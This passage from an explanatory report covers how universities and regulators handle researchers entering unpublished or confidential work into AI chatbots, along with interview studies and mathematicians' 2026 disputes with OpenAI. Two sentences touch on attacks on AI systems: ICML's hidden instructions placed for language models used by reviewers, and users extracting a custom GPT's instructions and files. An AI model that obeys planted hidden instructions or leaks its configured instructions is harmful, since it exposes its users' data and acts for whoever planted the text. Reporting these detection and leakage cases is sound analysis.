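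IDM's *Victorian agency breaches privacy through use of ChatGPT* describes a 2024 ruling by OVIC, the privacy regulator in the neighbouring state of Victoria. A child protection worker had used ChatGPT while drafting a report for the Children's Court. OVIC found that the worker's department had failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information and keep it accurate, and ordered it to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection workers.

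After an upload, organisations usually try to delete the data. Johns Hopkins Bayview told its employee to delete the prompt, the conversation and the file, and asked the AI company to delete its copy, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). Deleting quickly limits how long the provider keeps the records, but it can remove the only account of what the provider received. A researcher who has pasted in a restricted record should switch off model training in the chatbot's settings, tell the data protection office and save a copy of the chat in secure storage before deleting it.

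## What university rules require and whether researchers follow them

Oxford allows its chemists to put unpublished measurements into ChatGPT if they log in through the university, and relies on a contract with the provider to keep the data confidential. Leeds tries to protect the same kind of data by telling its chemists not to put it into any AI tool. Other universities want the model to run on their own machines.

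### Five universities' rules

The University of Oxford classifies its information as Public, Internal or Confidential. According to its guidance, *Use Generative AI services safely*, the information security team has approved ChatGPT Edu and Google Gemini for Confidential data when staff use them under the university's licence. Any other cloud tool needs a security assessment first. The university says it usually cannot complete one for free services, so researchers should keep confidential information out of them. Anyone who wants to enter personal data should also talk to the Information Compliance team, even when using an approved tool.

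Tools that a university has approved can still expose unpublished work to others inside it. Oxford warns that Microsoft's Copilot can read every file the user's account can open, and that people often manage file permissions badly. A postdoc who asks Copilot about alloys might get an answer based on another group's draft on a shared drive. ChatGPT Edu had a similar weakness that let colleagues see the names of each other's repositories.

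Oxford also has rules for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Researchers should not enter confidential data into one made by an outsider. They should leave unpublished material out of any custom GPT they share outside the university, because its users may be able to extract the instructions and documents inside. A lab that loads its protocols into a custom GPT and sends a collaborator the link may therefore have shared the protocols too.

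Columbia sorts data into four levels and puts unreleased research data in the second highest, Confidential. Ames separates public chatbots (the free and standard versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) from the tools Columbia has licensed, such as its ChatGPT Education workspace. Columbia IT publishes a table of the data levels each tool may handle, and a researcher with an unpublished dataset would be expected to use a licensed tool from that table. Opting out of training on a personal account would not be enough, because Columbia's contracts would still not cover the account.

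The University of Leeds' *Data restrictions and security* lists data that nobody may enter into any AI software, including personal information, copyrighted material without permission and "any data related to University Intellectual Property". Prompts count as data, so describing an invention in a prompt also breaks the rule. The university relaxes the rules only in exceptional cases, on systems that it hosts and IT Services has approved, and a faculty research ethics committee must authorise the work.

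This is hard to follow literally, because a researcher can hardly ask for help with a project the university owns without mentioning it. Leeds also strongly recommends Copilot, saying the enterprise version does not store prompts or use them for anything but the answer. If the list applies to Copilot too, it's unclear what that protection is for. Leeds says that providers consider prompts and answers their own intellectual property, which contradicts OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms. Researchers who notice the mistake may take the rest of the advice less seriously.

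The University of Wisconsin–Madison compares typing data into most non-enterprise AI tools to posting it on a public website. Its rules (UW–Madison, 2024) let staff enter public data into any tool and other data into tools the university has reviewed, but they prohibit entering sensitive, restricted or otherwise protected data into any generative tool. Researchers could therefore probably enter an unpublished table of melting points into a reviewed tool, but not patient records.

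KU Leuven in Belgium is stricter about confidential data. According to the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), its principle is that people should not enter personal or confidential information on platforms "not managed on proprietary servers". If "proprietary" means the university's own, this rules out even business accounts such as ChatGPT Edu, which runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

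| University | Who decides | Advice for a researcher with an unpublished dataset containing no personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Information security team | Use ChatGPT Edu or Gemini under the university's licence |
| Columbia | Columbia IT | Use a licensed tool that the current table allows for Confidential data |
| Leeds | IT Services and faculty research ethics committees | Use no AI tool if the data is university intellectual property, except on an approved university system |
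| Wisconsin–Madison | Risk executives, with advice from the chief technology officer | Use a reviewed tool, or none if the data counts as protected |
| KU Leuven | Not named in the Commission's summary | Use a model on the university's own servers if the data is confidential |

These offices mainly assess tools and answer questions. Oxford, Columbia, Leeds and Wisconsin do not state a penalty in this guidance, although Wisconsin points to existing policies on data and computer use. None of these universities can see what a researcher types into a personal account at home. Columbia's administrators cannot read prompts in the university's own workspace either, which protects researchers' privacy but makes the rules hard to enforce.

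### What a university needs to host its own model

Banning commercial chatbots costs a university almost nothing, but it leaves researchers without a tool and may push those in a hurry towards a personal account. A business account provides a tool under a contract that excludes training on their data, but the provider still holds a copy, which data-use agreements such as PhysioNet's may forbid. If the university runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider receives the data.

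The main obstacle is memory. A model's parameters have to fit in the fast memory of a graphics card, or several cards, for the model to answer quickly. Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits, and there are 8 bits in a byte, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs

70 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 GB.

To save space, engineers can round each parameter to one of only 16 possible values, which takes 4 bits. The answers get slightly worse, and the model needs

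70 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 35 billion bytes, or 35 GB.

That is just too much for a gaming card with 32 GB of memory, but it fits on a workstation card with 48 GB.

The model also needs memory for the text it is reading. It stores a set of numbers for each token in every layer so that it does not have to reprocess the whole document for each new word. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, usually at 2 bytes each. That is about 0.33 MB per token, or 3.3 GB for a 10,000-token manuscript. Twenty people with a manuscript each would need 66 GB, plus 35 GB for the parameters they share, for a total of about 100 GB. One good workstation can serve a lab, but a university with thousands of users needs far more hardware.

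Hosting a model also means giving up some capability. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best commercial ones, and they are far too large for a workstation. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has a trillion parameters and would need 500 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model is further behind. It can correct grammar, summarise a paper or label interview excerpts, but it probably could not translate a 160-page proof into Lean, as GPT-6 Astra did in 17 hours.

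The loss is therefore greatest for researchers who want help with a project's central idea, which is often the part they most want to keep secret. As a compromise, a lab can analyse its transcripts on a local model and ask a commercial one general questions about statistics, without including any data.

### The European Commission's guidelines

The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research in 2024 and released a third version in May 2026. The Commission advises researchers not to upload unpublished work, their own or anyone else's, to an external AI system unless they have assurances that nobody will reuse it, for example to train a model. It also advises them to find out who manages a tool and where it runs.

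The Commission does not say what counts as an assurance against reuse. A business contract should qualify. An opt-out on a personal account is weaker, because it prevents training on chats but still lets the provider's staff read them for safety reasons. It is unclear whether OpenAI's free programme for academics qualifies, because OpenAI may study how participants use ChatGPT, which is arguably a form of reuse.

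The Commission advises universities, where possible and necessary, to run AI tools that they govern themselves, either on their own machines or in the cloud. A trusted partner, such as another research organisation, may govern the tool instead, so a small university could share a larger one's system. The Commission also says these systems need proper security, especially if they connect to the internet. A badly run university server could be easier to break into than OpenAI's.

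Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's notice to researchers, *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*, highlights the guidelines' advice about working with third parties. A collaborator might use an AI tool to take notes in a meeting where a lab presents unpublished results. The tool's provider would then receive the results even if nobody in the lab used AI. The Commission suggests telling collaborators about this risk. Oxford goes further by barring unapproved transcription bots from Teams meetings.

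### Rules within labs

Few laboratories seem to publish their own rules, so most of the evidence about those rules comes from interviews. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 44 researchers, 40 of them master's or doctoral students, for *Investigating Novice Researchers’ Perceptions of Research Privacy Within LLM-Assisted Workflows*. One said that collaborators often require that only people edit a joint manuscript. Most participants had received little formal privacy training, and some said students could pass the online courses by guessing.

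A student who joins halfway through a project can easily miss an unwritten rule. A lab could list on one page which accounts its members may use, which datasets they must never upload and whom to ask. Collaborators should agree to these rules too, since any of them can upload the draft.

### What researchers do in practice

Some of these students worried that a chatbot would pass their ideas to a competitor, so they used chatbots more, to write faster and publish first. One admitted putting confidential documents into unapproved models to save time. Another uploaded an entire unpublished first draft, and a third student did not remove identifying details from interview transcripts before using them with a chatbot.

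Many participants tried to protect themselves.

| Precaution | Participants who described it | How well it is likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or disguising sensitive details | 15 of 44 | Well for names, poorly for ideas |
| Doing the core work by hand and using AI only for polishing | 9 | Well at first, though the polished draft still contains the idea |
| Splitting a dataset or manuscript into pieces | 7 | Partly, unless the chatbot's memory joins the pieces |
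| Switching off training and data sharing | 6 | Well against future training, not against storage |
| Asking the chatbot what it knows about them | 4 | Reveals what it remembers about the account, not what the provider trained on |

The last column is a judgement based on how chatbots work. Zhang and colleagues counted what people mentioned in open conversation, so other participants may have taken the same precautions without mentioning them. They recruited mostly through Chinese social media, and 28 of the 44 participants worked in the humanities or social sciences, so the counts may not hold for a physics department elsewhere.

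Two participants trusted paid subscriptions more with important manuscripts, although ChatGPT Plus and Pro train on chats by default. Some participants also believed that their work would disappear among the vast amount of training data. Zhang and colleagues call this a "dilution fallacy", but the experiments with planted text suggest that the belief is largely right for a manuscript that appears once in a huge dataset. It is less well supported for repeated drafts and for ideas.

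For another study, *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, think aloud while using AI tools in video sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The participants started from a published paper close to their own field, used the tools to find related work and proposed new research questions.

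Only two of the 15 participants mentioned what happens to their data. One worried that a provider would train on prompts and leak the research question. The other did not know what personal data the provider stored, where, or who could see it. Participants' workarounds dealt mostly with unreliable answers. All 15 judged papers partly by signs such as whether they knew the author's earlier work, and eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, sometimes repeatedly.

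Ten participants also limited AI to organising papers and other supporting tasks. They did this to keep control of their own judgement, but it would also keep some of their best ideas out of the chatbot. The study probably underestimates concern about confidentiality, because the main tasks used published papers and participants had little to protect. It also could not show which accounts participants normally use, because Gautam and colleagues set up the profiles for the two main tools.

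### Surveys of awareness and disclosure

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a survey of ordinary chatbot users, found that most participants did not know that providers could train on their data or that users could opt out. Half said they removed sensitive details before sending a message. Researchers may know more, but the students' trust in paid accounts suggests that not all do.

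No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have counted how many academics put confidential work into personal chatbot accounts. Studies have focused on whether authors admit to using AI, which is easier to check.

Times Higher Education's *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (2026) reports that nearly half of the journal authors surveyed by Oxford University Press did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026) examined nearly all US doctoral dissertations in science and engineering. It detected AI writing in 29% of those filed in 2026, but fewer than 5% disclosed any AI use. Many of those students may not have broken any rule, because the study found few universities whose AI policies explicitly cover dissertation research.

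Some researchers understandably hide their AI use. The European Commission cites research suggesting that readers may give a text a lower score if its author admits to using AI. A student who fears this is unlikely to ask the IT office which chatbot is safe for a thesis chapter. The Commission therefore asks universities to let people disclose AI use without worrying that it will count against them.

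### Whether any rule has changed behaviour

Nobody seems to have measured what researchers put into chatbots before and after a university introduced a confidentiality rule. The nearest evidence is self-reported. In interviews for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research* (2024), researchers said that university policies on AI writing had influenced whether they used AI to write. The same policies made them unsure about other uses, and some graduate students were careful because they feared punishment. A rule about writing can therefore discourage researchers from using AI without telling them how to handle an interview transcript.

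ICML's hidden instructions are firmer evidence that rules are not enough. They caught 506 reviewers who had used a language model after agreeing not to. But ICML had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many more would have used one without the rule.

A university could test its own policy fairly cheaply by giving business accounts to half its departments a term before the others and anonymously surveying both groups about where they put unpublished work. OpenAI's programme for academics allows a similar comparison, because a lottery decided which applicants got the first 10,000 seats. Winners and losers should be similar on average, so any later difference in how much confidential work they put into ordinary personal accounts would probably be due to the programme.

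### How mathematicians responded after September 2026

Mathematicians had begun to organise before the Navier–Stokes dispute. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June 2026, called for action on the challenges AI poses for mathematical research. The reaction became much stronger after OpenAI's announcement on 8 September.

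Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that 25 holders of the Fields Medal signed a statement that week about a "severe misalignment" between AI companies' goals and those of mathematics. One was Terence Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. The same week, a group of mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics. Their main concern was that companies were mass-producing proofs at the expense of human understanding, and they said much less about the confidentiality of drafts.

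OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board. They chose instead to form an independent group of nine, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which takes no payment. One member, Hairer (2026), writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides its technical support and that members may speak freely in public, apart from "obvious confidentiality requirements". The group can advise companies but has no power over them.

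AGMAI issued its recommendations on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had replied to its request for views. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), it asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. If they continue, AGMAI asks them to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. They should also explain how they came to use AI on each problem, and cite the papers that first introduced an idea even if the model found it independently.

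These rules cover what companies publish and don't restrict what they do with drafts users type in. They would still have helped in the Buckmaster case. OpenAI would have had to publish the prompts, which might show when the word "forced" first appeared, and would have been expected to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom its summary of earlier work left out.

On 6 October OpenAI released more than 700 files of mathematical work. The Association for Human Mathematics objected the next day that OpenAI had ignored the advisory group's request to stop. It urged mathematicians "to discontinue their work with OpenAI" (AHM, 2026) but did not say whether that included using ChatGPT. A mathematician who stopped using ChatGPT would keep future drafts away from OpenAI, but would still have to decide whether to use Claude and Gemini.

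Universities do not seem to have publicly changed their rules on unpublished research because of the September disputes. The Wisconsin rules date from August 2024 and Columbia's guidance from February 2026, when researchers mainly worried that a model might repeat a draft to a stranger. Neither includes advice for researchers whose chatbot provider may be working on the same problem.
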